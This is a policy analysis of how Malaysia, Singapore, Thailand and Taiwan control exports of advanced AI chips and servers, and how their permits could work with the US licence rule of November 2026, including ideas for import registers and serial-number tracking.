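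Electronics and computers should follow in 2027. DHL's guide *What Are Dual-Use Items (DUI)?* gives the ministry's timetable as categories 7 to 9 (navigation, marine and aerospace goods) within 2026 and categories 1 to 6 within 2027. Alvarez & Marsal's *Thailand's Export Control Regime* (2026) mentions only that further categories may arrive around the turn of the year. The 2027 date could slip, since the committee had planned to start the first phase in early 2026. Alvarez & Marsal (2025) counted 1,775 dual-use items, including 237 in electronics and 21 in computers, and put the exports concerned at 3.51 trillion baht, or roughly 30% of Thailand's total.

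Even then, an AI chip may not need a permit. Thailand took most of its list from the EU's 2023 dual-use list, while the total processing performance (TPP) thresholds come from a unilateral US rule. Unless the ministry adds an entry like the US entry 3A090, officials will have to decide whether each server fits a general entry for computers or encryption.

The procedure would suit a chip permit well. An exporter classifies the goods online and applies with a technical specification and an end-use statement. In the statement, the end user confirms that the goods will not be used in weapons programmes or re-exported against the rules. According to PwC Thailand's *Implementation of export control licensing requirement on Dual-Use Items (DUI)* (2026), a permit lasts 90 days and covers one shipment to one consignee. The exporter notifies the Department of Foreign Trade before shipment and again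 within 30 days after it, and the department can demand proof that the goods reached the end user.

The customs computer then blocks any shipment under a flagged tariff code unless the exporter enters a permit reference or an exemption. Many harmless goods share a tariff code with controlled ones, so an exporter whose product falls below the technical criteria enters the code "Exempt 99", as The Nation Thailand explained when the first phase began. If Thailand adds AI servers to the system, a smuggler could enter this code too, but an investigator could later use the manufacturer's datasheet to disprove that written statement about the goods.

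For now, Thai officials have a narrower power. Baker McKenzie's *Updates on Thailand's export control and dual-use items regulations* describes a 2021 notification under which the police, the army and other agencies can report a suspicious shipment to the Department of Foreign Trade. If the department finds a risk of weapons proliferation, it can send the exporter a notice forbidding export, transit or transhipment. A Thai exporter has no duty under this notification until the notice arrives, whereas Malaysian exporters must judge for themselves whether a shipment is suspicious. An exporter who ships after receiving the notice is easy to prosecute, but officials must first find the shipment and connect it with weapons. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of 200,000 baht, although customs law allows up to ten years in prison and forfeiture for exporting prohibited goods.

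The Thai government can also put pressure on companies through customs checks and investment incentives. In May 2026, after unconfirmed reports that firms in Thailand were sending Nvidia chips to China, the Board of Investment announced joint checks with customs on all electronics imports and exports. The Nation Thailand reported that firms caught misstating the origin of their exports would lose their investment incentives. This penalty would not affect trading firms that receive no incentives. In November, a Thai vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to act against data centres that re-export high-end chips, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

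### Taiwan: control at the factory

A permit in Taiwan would apply much earlier in a server's life. TrendForce's *Taiwan Reportedly Mulls Tighter AI Chip Export Rules on China Beyond Huawei* (2026) names Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec among the firms that assemble Nvidia and AMD systems for data centres worldwide. These large exporters know exactly which chips are in each machine, so officials could identify the goods far more easily than at a busy transhipment port.

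Taiwan's International Trade Administration keeps a control list, the Strategic High-Tech Commodities list, that does not yet include AI servers. For now, the most important controls apply to named buyers. In June 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC to a separate list of entities that Taiwanese businesses need a permit to export to (CNN, 2025). A year later the administration added another 265 entities, in countries including China, Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. This control does not cover Chinese buyers that are not on the list, such as new trading companies.

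In October 2026 Economic Affairs Minister Kung Ming-hsin said that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its controlled goods. This would make unauthorised shipments to China a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Kung gave no starting date. At present, officials can warn sellers that they may be breaking US rules, but prosecutors have to rely on some other local offence to bring charges. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* gives the planned penalty as five years. Hamamoto (2026), in *Taiwan SHTC List*, a guide from an export-control software company, puts the existing maximum under the Act at seven years, with fines of up to about NT$3 million.

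Taiwan can change the list quickly. According to Hamamoto, the administration published a draft on 17 November 2025 that added 18 items, including advanced 3D printers, chipmaking tools and quantum computers. It took comments for 60 days and brought the change into force on 11 February 2026, with no exemption for open orders. Adding an entry for AI servers on the same timetable would take less than three months.

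The plan's reach is less clear. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported in June that Taiwan was considering a performance threshold for all customers in China. In November, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry would align its regulations with the US foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with Washington. That rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad, and Taiwan's controls generally have no such reach. Taiwan might align with it by listing the same goods, or it might also try to control them after they leave Taiwan. If it only lists the goods and restricts shipments to China, a Taiwanese factory could still lawfully send a server to Johor, and Taiwanese law would not stop a Malaysian trader from sending it on to Shenzhen.

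### The laws compared

| Host | Main law | AI chips and servers in December 2026 | Transit and transhipment | What the exporter must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 (catch-all) | Chips and computers that meet US-style thresholds, subject to a weapons condition | Yes | Assessment form, re-export licence, manufacturer's classification |
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 | Only goods that fit a general list entry or have a likely weapons use | Yes, for the same goods | A permit for those goods; accurate declarations for all goods |
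| Thailand | Trade control law of 2019 | No permit yet; electronics and computers due in 2027 | Permits cover exports and re-exports only; officials can stop other movements by notice | For categories in force: specification, end-use statement, notices before and after shipment |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Permit for sales to listed buyers; entry for AI servers planned | Undecided for AI servers | For controlled goods: end-user statement, contract, specification |

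Japan, South Korea and the EU also have dual-use controls. *Strengthening Strategic Trade Governance in the Semiconductor Age* (Badrul Hisham, 2025) lists all three among the governments that have tightened their rules on high-performance computing or chipmaking equipment. The specific changes it mentions mostly concern chip production. Japan's 2024 additions cover advanced semiconductor technology and specialised imaging systems, and the EU's 2025 additions cover equipment for making and testing semiconductors. Such controls can slow a rival chip industry, but they do not stop someone from shipping a finished server. The EU has a common control list, but national authorities issue the licences.

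UN Security Council Resolution 1540, the 2004 resolution behind the Malaysian and Thai laws, requires every state to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. This duty applies to Indonesia, Brazil, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates as well as the countries in the table, but it does not oblige any of them to control an AI server bought for civilian work.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement does not settle the matter

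Many entries on national control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has kept common lists of conventional weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. The United States, Japan, South Korea and nearly all EU members belong to it. China and Taiwan are not members, though Taiwan follows the lists voluntarily. A host that copies the lists gets definitions its trading partners already use and can tell China that it is applying an international standard.

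Members can change the multilateral lists only by consensus, and Russia is a member. The United States adopted its AI chip thresholds on its own, so a host that promises to follow multilateral lists, as Singapore does, has not promised to adopt those thresholds, though it may still do so. The EU, for example, has a "500 series" of entries for items it controls without multilateral agreement.

The Wassenaar lists cover some powerful computers, but the main computer entry measures them by "adjusted peak performance", which counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and the H100 is far faster at 16 bits than at 64, so the measure ignores most of what makes it useful for AI. Removing most of a chip's 64-bit circuits would lower its score without making it worse at training models. The measure also adds up processors that work together, so a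 large server may meet the entry when a GPU on its own does not. Encryption functions can bring a server under another entry. Prosecutors in Singapore or Thailand might win a case on one of these grounds, but two servers of similar value to an AI company could be treated differently.

Even if the members agreed on an entry for AI chips, each government would still decide which licences to grant. Each would also decide how to punish violations, since the Arrangement has no customs officers or courts.

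### Catch-all, list or false declaration

| Legal basis | What it catches | What it misses | What a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons catch-all | Any goods, including chips below every threshold | Civilian AI work, whatever its scale | A link to weapons and, usually, that the exporter knew or suspected it |
| Control list | Every export above the threshold without a permit | Chips just below the threshold | That the goods meet the entry and the exporter had no permit |
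| List of named buyers | Sales to known risks | New companies and middlemen | That a listed buyer was the real customer |
| Fraud or false declaration | Lies to suppliers or customs about any goods | Openly declared shipments | What the exporter stated, that it was false and, for fraud, dishonesty |

Of these legal bases, a control list is the best for ordinary diversion, because most of the evidence is at the port. But lawful exporters must also apply for permits, including a data centre that is only moving old servers to a sister site.

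A host still needs a catch-all for goods that the list leaves out, such as a large batch of older GPUs for a missile institute. It can draft the catch-all more broadly than Malaysia or Singapore did. The EU's, for instance, extends to goods for military use in countries under an arms embargo. A prosecutor would then have to prove a military use, which is easier than proving a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the broader catch-all would not cover the shopping assistant either.

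False-declaration offences become more useful once a control list covers the chips. An exporter who needs no permit can write "AI server, Shenzhen" on the form and has no reason to lie. Once the chips are listed, the exporter has to apply for a permit, ship openly without one or misdescribe the goods, and the last two are offences. Singapore already has false-declaration offences. Adding chips to its existing list would create the permit requirement and extend the Act's rules on transit and brokering to them.

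### US origin or performance

A host that wants to control only the chips that concern the United States would have difficulty enforcing a criminal law limited to goods of "US origin". Customs authorities usually assign a product to the country where it last underwent substantial transformation, so a strict reading would exclude many of the machines the rule is meant to cover. Prosecutors would have to trace each server's manufacturing history, and the paperwork may be inadequate. According to *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a Business Times article by a PwC customs adviser, some exporters who relied on their suppliers' declarations could not substantiate their own origin claims.

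The host could instead cover goods "subject to the EAR". This would include chips made in Taiwan that fall under the foreign direct product rule. But a local court would have to decide a question of US law, perhaps using evidence about the machines in a foreign factory. The scope of the offence would also change whenever BIS changed its regulations, without a vote in the host's parliament.

A rule based on performance alone avoids both problems. The prosecutor identifies the chip and compares its TPP and performance density with the legal limits. The rule also covers accelerators designed in China, so it restricts some harmless trade. For example, a data centre would need a permit to return a faulty Huawei accelerator to Shenzhen for repair, even though the chip came from China. The host can allow this with a general permit for returns and repairs. Proof could be harder for Chinese-designed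 chips if the maker publishes no reliable datasheet, since the prosecution might then need a laboratory to test them.

### Chips alone, or boards and servers too

A permit that covered only loose chips would miss most of the trade, because data centres buy whole servers. TrendForce, citing Tom's Hardware, reports that the chipmaker TSMC already cannot make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, but that Taiwan's present rules do little to stop servers containing such chips from reaching China through later sales. US regulations cover both chips and servers, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

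A trader could evade a rule that covers only complete computers by removing the board that holds eight GPUs, shipping it separately and fitting it into a new case in China. The rule therefore has to name chips, assembled boards and computers. Malaysia's annex does so by covering "electronic assemblies" and components.

The threshold should apply to each chip, even inside a server. If officials added up the scores of all the processors in a machine, a rack of weak chips for ordinary office work could exceed 4,800. With a per-chip threshold, one H100 is enough to bring the server under control, and the prosecutor has to identify only that chip.

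### Exports, transit, brokering and local resale

A permit requirement that applies only to exports covers a server that a Thai data centre sells abroad, but not one that changes ships in a Thai port on its way from Europe to China. The Thai committee has promised only to study controls on transit and transhipment, and it wants to avoid unnecessary burdens on business. Malaysia's directive already covers both. Transit and transhipment cases are harder to prosecute because the sender and the buyer may both be abroad, leaving only a carrier or freight forwarder to charge. If the offence requires knowledge of the contents, a forwarder who received a false description has a defence. Officers can still stop the shipment, provided the law lets them detain goods without first identifying an offender.

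Brokering controls cover people who arrange a sale of goods that never enter the country. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) acknowledged that Nvidia had booked 22% of its sales to entities with operations in Singapore, while only about 1% of the chips physically arrived. Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect the rest. A brokering offence would let prosecutors charge a Singapore middleman who arranged a shipment from Taiwan to China, but they would have to prove it from emails, contracts and bank records because the chips would not pass through Singapore. Singapore's Act already covers brokering of strategic goods, so again only a list entry for AI chips is missing.

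A host country's export law usually does not cover resale within its borders. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule does require a licence for transfers of advanced chips within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting conditions. A host could create its own duty to report such sales or seek approval for them, which would expose a trading firm that buys servers from a respectable data centre before the servers reach a port. To enforce that duty, officials would need to know who owned each server before and after the sale, which customs papers filed at export do not record.

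## How a host permit fits with a US licence

Malaysia's permit applies when chips leave the country. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also required a licence to bring them into Malaysia and another to transfer them within the country. An operator in Johor may therefore need BIS's approval to buy a server, further BIS approval to sell it within Malaysia, and both governments' approval to send it abroad.

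### The licence requirement for five countries

The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says in the rule's summary that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It later calls the risk "unacceptable", which is a stronger claim, since almost any busy trading hub has a higher risk than normal. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) links the choice of countries to fears that controlled items were reaching China and other countries of concern without authorisation.

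The destination alone triggers the licence requirement, so a supplier has to apply even if it has no reason for suspicion. The requirement covers chips, servers and related software and technology, and most licence exceptions are unavailable, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exception for manufacturing advanced computing products is still available in some circumstances, which may matter to server assemblers in the region. Qualifying shipments already in transit had a 30-day grace period.

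Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt when they are the ultimate consignee or end user. The exemption applies only if the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports to BIS each month, by the first business day of the following month. For servers delivered in January 2027, the deadline is Monday 1 February. Each report identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports would be useful to MITI because the Malaysian assessment form has no field for ultimate parents, but MITI will see them only if BIS shares them.

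The exemption probably exists because BIS can punish an American parent company directly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the exemption does not override other export controls, including the rule's separate control on data centres that serve restricted-country companies. It also depends on who receives the chips. If an American-owned data centre in Johor sells 16 servers to a Malaysian company next door, the sale needs a licence because the exemption does not cover the buyer.

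A Malaysian-owned operator has fewer ways to avoid applying for each purchase, because the November rule abolished the Data Center Validated End User Authorization, under which BIS could approve a data centre in advance. The National Law Review explains that factories also have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a designer in the five countries is not a controlled data-centre chip. This gives governments that want a local chip-design industry another reason to seek removal from the list.

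The rule also extends the requirement to "any additional country designated by the Secretary of Commerce". The Secretary must first consult either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so could add a country without consulting the State Department. The five countries are themselves additions to an older list. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

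### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a separate arrangement. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would move the country from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group with easier access to many controlled goods. BIS also approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers without a licence (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026).

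The November rule then created a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS probably needed the separate requirement because the UAE had left D:4. Without it, an unapproved trading company in Dubai might have gained the licence-free access that BIS meant for a few named buyers.

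The UAE offered more than export controls in return. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its promise to match investments in American AI infrastructure, and its commitment to prevent diversion. The announcement does not mention a UAE permit for outgoing chips, so it is weak evidence that Malaysia could earn similar treatment by improving inspections at its ports. It does show that BIS is willing to approve foreign companies by name, which a Malaysian or Thai operator might prefer to an exemption based on American ownership.

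### How BIS judges a host's controls

BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. The National Law Review says it considers the impact on US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export control regime, and the country's coordination with BIS on export enforcement. The last two mean that the decision on a private company's order depends partly on a government's performance. A Malaysian bank that wants 20 servers to detect fraud could have excellent records and still be refused because BIS distrusts Malaysian port inspections, which the bank can do little about.

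The National Law Review's account gives no measure of effectiveness, and it describes a mechanism for adding countries but none for removing them. The account is a short summary and may have left out either one, so a host government should ask BIS directly. Even if the rule has no removal mechanism, BIS can remove a country by amending its regulations, much as it changed the UAE's status. The five governments can also request published criteria during the rule's comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

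US officials already judge other countries' export controls when they review some exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, officials reviewing exports of goods related to chemical and biological weapons consider the "extent and effectiveness" of export controls in the importing country and any country the goods will pass through. For nuclear-related goods, they consider whether the recipient state has sufficient controls of the kind described in UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

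That resolution would be a poor standard for AI chips. It concerns only weapons of mass destruction, so a country could fully meet its UN obligations and still have no controls on the chip diversion that worries BIS.

US rules on chipmaking equipment contain a more precise test. *Regional stability*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), gives the text in force in June 2026. Certain foreign-made equipment needs a US licence to go to China unless the exporter is in a country with equivalent controls and has no headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Equivalent" means the country has the item on its control list and "applies the same license review policy". A company unsure which countries qualify can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

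Malaysia would probably fail this test if BIS applied it to chips. Its annex copies the US thresholds, but the chips are not on the Strategic Items List, and the law directs officials to focus on weapons of mass destruction, a narrower concern than BIS's. Listing the chips and publishing a matching review policy would fix both problems. But the test covers only a country's law and policy, and the word "effectiveness" suggests that BIS will also consider results.

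Results are harder to judge. Ten seizures in a year could mean that customs officers are alert or that smuggling is common, and no seizures could mean that the rule is working or that nobody inspected the shipments. BIS would learn more from the number of inspections, the time a host takes to answer requests, and what happens after a tip-off. It would also have to account for its own part in cooperation, since it would be unfair to rate a host lower for an investigation that stalled because Washington did not share information. The Megaspeed case raises this concern.

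### Who has to approve what

The table shows how the two systems divide up ordinary transactions. It follows MITI's broad reading of its directive, under which every export of chips in the annex goes through the Secretariat. It assumes that the chips are subject to the EAR, that nobody plans a forbidden use, and that no restricted-country company is involved except in the last row.

| Transaction | US licence | Malaysian permit |
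|---|---|---|
| Supplier sends servers to a Malaysian-owned site in Johor | Yes | No, because the goods are arriving |
| Supplier sends servers to an American-owned site in Johor | No, but a monthly report | No |
| Johor operator sells servers to a Malaysian company next door | Yes | No, because nothing leaves the country |
| American-owned operator sends servers from Johor to its own site in Jakarta | No, but a monthly report | Yes |
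| Johor operator sends servers to a Japanese company in Osaka | Normally no | Yes |
| Johor operator returns a faulty server to its maker in California | No, because this is not a re-export | Yes |
| Johor trader sends H200s to an approved buyer in Shanghai | Yes | Yes |

Ownership can change these answers. If the company in Osaka belonged to a group in Shenzhen, the shipment would need a US licence, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble to BIS's November rule also treats a shipment as being "for" a restricted company if that company is the direct or indirect purchaser, even if someone else receives the goods.

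If both governments approve an export, the exporter can ship only what both approvals allow. For example, if the US licence covers 1,000 H200s and the Malaysian permit covers 500, the exporter can ship only 500. US licences usually last four years, while a single-use Malaysian permit lasts six months at most, so an exporter with a large order may have to renew the permit several times under the same US licence.

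The H200 case in the last row may require an extra step, because BIS requires the chips to be independently tested in the United States. H200s that went straight from an Asian factory to Johor may not have had that test. Their owner might have to send them to the United States first, and that shipment would need its own Malaysian permit.

**The United States approves and the host refuses.** The chips stay where they are, because a US licence allows a shipment but does not oblige the host to let it through. A host might refuse because it has its own intelligence about the buyer or wants to keep scarce computing power at home. In Malaysia, the exporter could not go to court to dispute the minister's view of the national interest.

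**The host approves an export that the United States refuses.** A Malaysian permit protects the exporter from a charge of exporting without one, but it is no defence under US law. The Secretariat can avoid the conflict by refusing the permit, which it has the power to do when a country that regulates the goods has not approved their export. A host that knowingly approved such shipments would risk having them count against it in future licence reviews. It could also face the consequences that the Bureau of Industry and Security may consider for countries that "tolerate evasion", which include downgrading their status in the US export control system.

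A conflict can also arise after both governments have approved an export, because BIS can suspend or revoke its licence before the goods leave. Malaysian customs would still see a valid permit. The host can prevent this by making the permit conditional on the US licence remaining in force, although port officers would need a quick way to check the licence's status.

The exporter has to apply to BIS first, because Malaysia wants the US licence attached to the permit application. US regulations set a 90-day limit for deciding licence applications, but certain delays do not count towards it, including time spent seeking end-use assurances from a foreign government. If BIS asked to see the Malaysian permit before deciding, each government would be waiting for the other. Either could solve this by granting an approval that takes effect once the exporter has the other government's approval.

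### When there is no US licence to attach

The table lists a Malaysian permit but no US licence for three shipments, to Jakarta, Osaka and California. Malaysia's directive still calls for a re-export licence in these cases. The assessment form allows for the licence to be missing, but neither document says what would replace it.

The best substitute would be a statement from BIS. An exporter can get one by applying for a licence it does not expect to need. Under US licensing procedures, BIS returns such an application with a notice that no licence is required. An advisory opinion could serve the same purpose. Both routes take time, and BIS would not want thousands of unnecessary applications.

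For routine shipments, a signed explanation from the exporter should be enough. It would give the chip's classification, the destination, the end user and its ultimate parent, and the reason why US law requires no licence. For the Jakarta shipment, the operator could attach a copy of its monthly report to BIS or, if the report is not yet due, a promise to send one. For the faulty server, the operator would explain that a return to the United States is not a re-export. MITI could check these points against the manufacturer's classification and company records, and could refuse the permit if the explanation was false.

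From 2017, BIS required companies sending certain controlled goods to Hong Kong to obtain a copy of the Hong Kong import licence first. If Hong Kong law required no licence, BIS accepted a written statement from the Hong Kong government saying so. A similar rule covered re-exports from Hong Kong. The United States stopped treating Hong Kong separately from China in 2020, but the same approach would suit Malaysia, which could use its directive to require "a re-export licence or evidence that none is required".

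That wording would also help with a Chinese-designed accelerator outside US jurisdiction. The directive covers such a chip if it meets the thresholds, but BIS cannot license it. Read literally, the directive would require the chip's owner to attach a licence that might not exist.

### Following the US decision or making one

A host can base its permit on the US decision. The exporter shows a US licence, and officials check that it is genuine and matches the goods before issuing the permit. This keeps the host's costs down because it does not need analysts who can trace a buyer's owners through several countries. The exporter is also unlikely to receive contradictory answers from the two governments. However, the host needs a reliable contact at BIS to verify licences, since smugglers may forge them.

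This method gives the host no US decision to follow when US law requires no licence, as with the servers for Osaka. If officials approve every such shipment automatically, a smuggler can name a harmless buyer in Japan and redirect the goods later. The method also changes the host's policy whenever US policy changes. When BIS eased its review of H200 sales to China in January 2026, a host using this method would have relaxed its own policy on the same day without deciding to.

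A host that makes its own decision can examine the buyer in Osaka, cover accelerators from any country and refuse a sale that the US approved. But it needs trained staff, information about foreign companies and a policy on which risks it will accept. Lawful exporters may have to wait for two full reviews. The host also becomes responsible for its decisions, so it cannot blame BIS if it approves a buyer who turns out to be a front.

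Malaysia combines the two. It asks for the US licence, but the Secretariat also collects information on the end user and can refuse a permit for its own reasons. This is a sensible division of work because, when a shipment needs a US licence, officials can rely on BIS for most of the research into the buyer and concentrate on whether the goods match the paperwork. That leaves them more time for shipments that BIS has not reviewed. A host that hopes for US recognition will need to show that it can decide well on those shipments, because the equivalence test for chipmaking equipment depends on the host's own review policy.

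### Earlier bargains over re-exports

The United States has rewarded countries for controlling re-exports before. During the Cold War, it coordinated controls on sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members were mainly NATO countries and Japan. Companies in neutral countries also bought Western computers and machine tools and could resell them. The US government negotiated export control agreements with these countries under section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress strengthened the section in the 1980s by requiring the Commerce Department to treat exports to a country like exports to a CoCom member if that country agreed to restrictions comparable in practice to CoCom's.

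Countries such as Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland gained easier access to American technology in this way. In return, they controlled re-exports of Western goods and cooperated on enforcement, while staying outside the alliance. The United States gave up some scrutiny of individual sales and gained the help of local officials, who had legal powers at borders where US officials had none.

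Section 5(k) of the 1979 Act based its standard on how controls worked in practice, much as BIS now weighs effectiveness. It also specified what a host would receive for meeting that standard. The considerations that the National Law Review lists for the five countries include no such promise. Even if Malaysia improved its controls, BIS could refuse an application on other grounds. Congress repealed most of the Act in 2018, so a host cannot rely on section 5(k) today.

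A modern agreement would also be harder to reach. CoCom members had agreed on what to control, and the neutral countries joined an existing system. Today, the United States alone sets the AI chip thresholds. A host that adopts them in exchange for easier access to chips has to trust that Washington will not change the terms the following year.

A more recent arrangement works item by item. On 6 September 2024 BIS published a rule creating worldwide licence requirements for goods and technology such as quantum computers and the designs of certain advanced transistors. The rule's title, as cited in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR* (2024), describes the controls as "Consistent With Controls Implemented by International Partners". The rule also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which removes the licence requirement for a listed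 item going to a country that has adopted an equivalent control on it. BIS publishes a table of eligible countries and items, and can add a country without renegotiating the whole arrangement.

The partner government accepts limits on its own exports by adopting the control, and in return its companies can get the goods without a US licence. The United States no longer reviews those sales in advance, but a second government now restricts the same item. This exception does not cover AI chips, but a host could propose a similar bargain for them. Malaysia, for example, would add the chips to its Strategic Items List with a matching review policy, and BIS would remove the licence requirement for approved or well-documented buyers there.

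BIS would have good reason to hesitate. The first IEC countries included close allies with long-established licensing systems, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose the five countries in the November rule because it thinks chips leak out of them, and a new list entry does not stop leaks by itself. A trial with a small group of buyers would be more realistic. BIS could add buyers if inspections found the servers in place, or end the trial if they did not.

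The oldest of these arrangements, the import certificate system, dealt with single shipments. Before the US exporter applied for a licence, the buyer asked its own government for a certificate. The buyer promised to import the goods and not to send them elsewhere without that government's approval. The exporter filed the certificate with its licence application. After the goods arrived, the buyer could get a delivery verification from its customs service and send it back as proof.

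The exporter got a stronger licence application, the buyer got the goods, and the US government got a promise that the buyer's own government could enforce. The host government took on some paperwork but learned which goods were coming before they arrived. BIS dropped most of these requirements in 2015.

Import certificates would suit the five-country licence requirement better than they suited much of the ordinary trade they once covered. The number of large AI chip orders is manageable, and BIS already has to review each one from a buyer outside the exemption. MITI could certify that a buyer had promised not to export the servers without a permit, and BIS could require that certificate in the licence application. Malaysia would then have a record of the chips before they reached Johor, and a broken promise to its own government would be easier to punish than a breach of the EAR. However,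 the old delivery verification had a serious limitation, because it confirmed that the goods had entered the country but not that they were still there a year later.

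## Import records and tracing: knowing which chips are in the country

Malaysia's exit permit works only for servers that someone declares or an officer happens to find. When a trader ships a server out under a false description, officials can discover the loss later only if they have a record of its arrival and check whether the server is still in the country. Malaysia has few such records. It requires no permit to import AI chips, and the July 2025 directive applies only to chips leaving the country or passing through.

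Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of importers so that his ministry and customs could set up records and check whether equipment later left the country. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he blamed the lack of customer records for Malaysia's difficulty in enforcing the new US rules.

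In November, Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review of whether companies had re-exported chips brought into or routed through the country, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). Without a list of the chips that arrived, the reviewers have to start from companies' own records or from machines found abroad.

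### Who has a list of buyers

The United States may not have the complete list that Johari wants. Until 19 November 2026, a supplier could send advanced chips to most Malaysian buyers without a US licence, so BIS has no applications for those sales. US exporters file the consignee's name when goods leave the United States, but a server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Johor generates no such filing. BIS will learn more about new shipments through licence applications and the monthly reports from American-owned companies. US law keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest, so Malaysia would not automatically receive that information.

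Suppliers know more about the older sales. Johari has also urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell the finished machines to data centres or distributors, so officials would have to compile the list from several companies. The server maker Gigabyte, for example, confirmed that servers found in a Shanghai data centre had first gone to a Malaysian customer.

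A supplier's list shows only the first buyer, who may have since sold the server, and it does not distinguish front companies from other customers. Officials can still use the list to check an importer's declarations, because the importer does not compile it. If a supplier has shipped 200 servers to a firm in Selangor and the firm has declared 150, officials know to ask the firm about the other 50.

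### Import declarations and customs codes

Importers already file customs declarations, but the product codes on them are too broad to pick out AI chips. Most countries use the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit codes based on the type of product, not its performance. A complete server usually falls under heading 8471, along with laptops and office computers. Circuit boards for computers often fall under 8473, and loose chips under 8542, whose code for processors covers phone chips as well as H100s.

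Countries can add their own digits to customs codes, so Malaysia could create a separate code for computers that meet the thresholds in its export directive. The importer would still choose the code, and a dishonest one could declare the computers as ordinary servers. Customs could use prices to look for wrong codes, since an eight-GPU server costs many times as much as an office server, but an importer who lies about the code can also lie about the value.

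Malaysia could go further and require a permit for each import, since its Customs Act already lets the finance minister make imports conditional on a licence. This would let MITI reject a buyer before the chips arrive. However, BIS now reviews most buyers outside the exemption for American-owned companies, and a second review would delay lawful projects without adding much information. A compulsory declaration would be enough for a register if it gave the model, the serial numbers, the owner and its ultimate parent, and the address where the servers will run.

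Besides the declaration, customs could issue a delivery verification, as under the old import certificate system, to expose shipments that never reached Malaysia. To cover chips that leave later, Malaysia could ask owners to renew the declaration every year, although after the first year officials would be relying on the owner's word unless they inspected the site.

### Serial numbers

With a register of serial numbers, officials could look for particular machines instead of comparing totals. The importer would enter each server when it arrived, and the owner would update the entry when the server was sold, moved, repaired or retired. When MITI issued an export permit, it would mark the serial numbers of the servers covered as gone. MITI would first have to add a field for serial numbers to its assessment form.

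The register needs the serial numbers of each server and its GPUs. Otherwise a trader could remove the eight-GPU board, ship it abroad and leave a correctly labelled case in the rack. With both sets of numbers, officials could also spot a permit application for a server that never arrived, or a GPU that two data centres claim to have. If police abroad found a registered server, Malaysia could identify its last declared owner the same day.

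Owners would need to file a one-off declaration for servers already in Malaysia. An owner whose servers had already gone to China would have a reason to leave them out, and officials would need suppliers' lists to notice the omission. Records would also go out of date whenever owners forgot to report a sale, which is likely if the law has no penalty for it.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November Johari announced that Malaysia would legally require data centres to disclose information including their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), which cites Malaysia's national news agency, he also wants to know where each data centre is and which operators and large cloud companies are involved. He said that 55 of the 117 approved projects had begun operating. The government plans to notify all 117 once Washington officially communicates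 its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

Johari told The Star in a written reply that the duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. MITI is gathering customer information in the meantime, but compulsory disclosure could be many months away.

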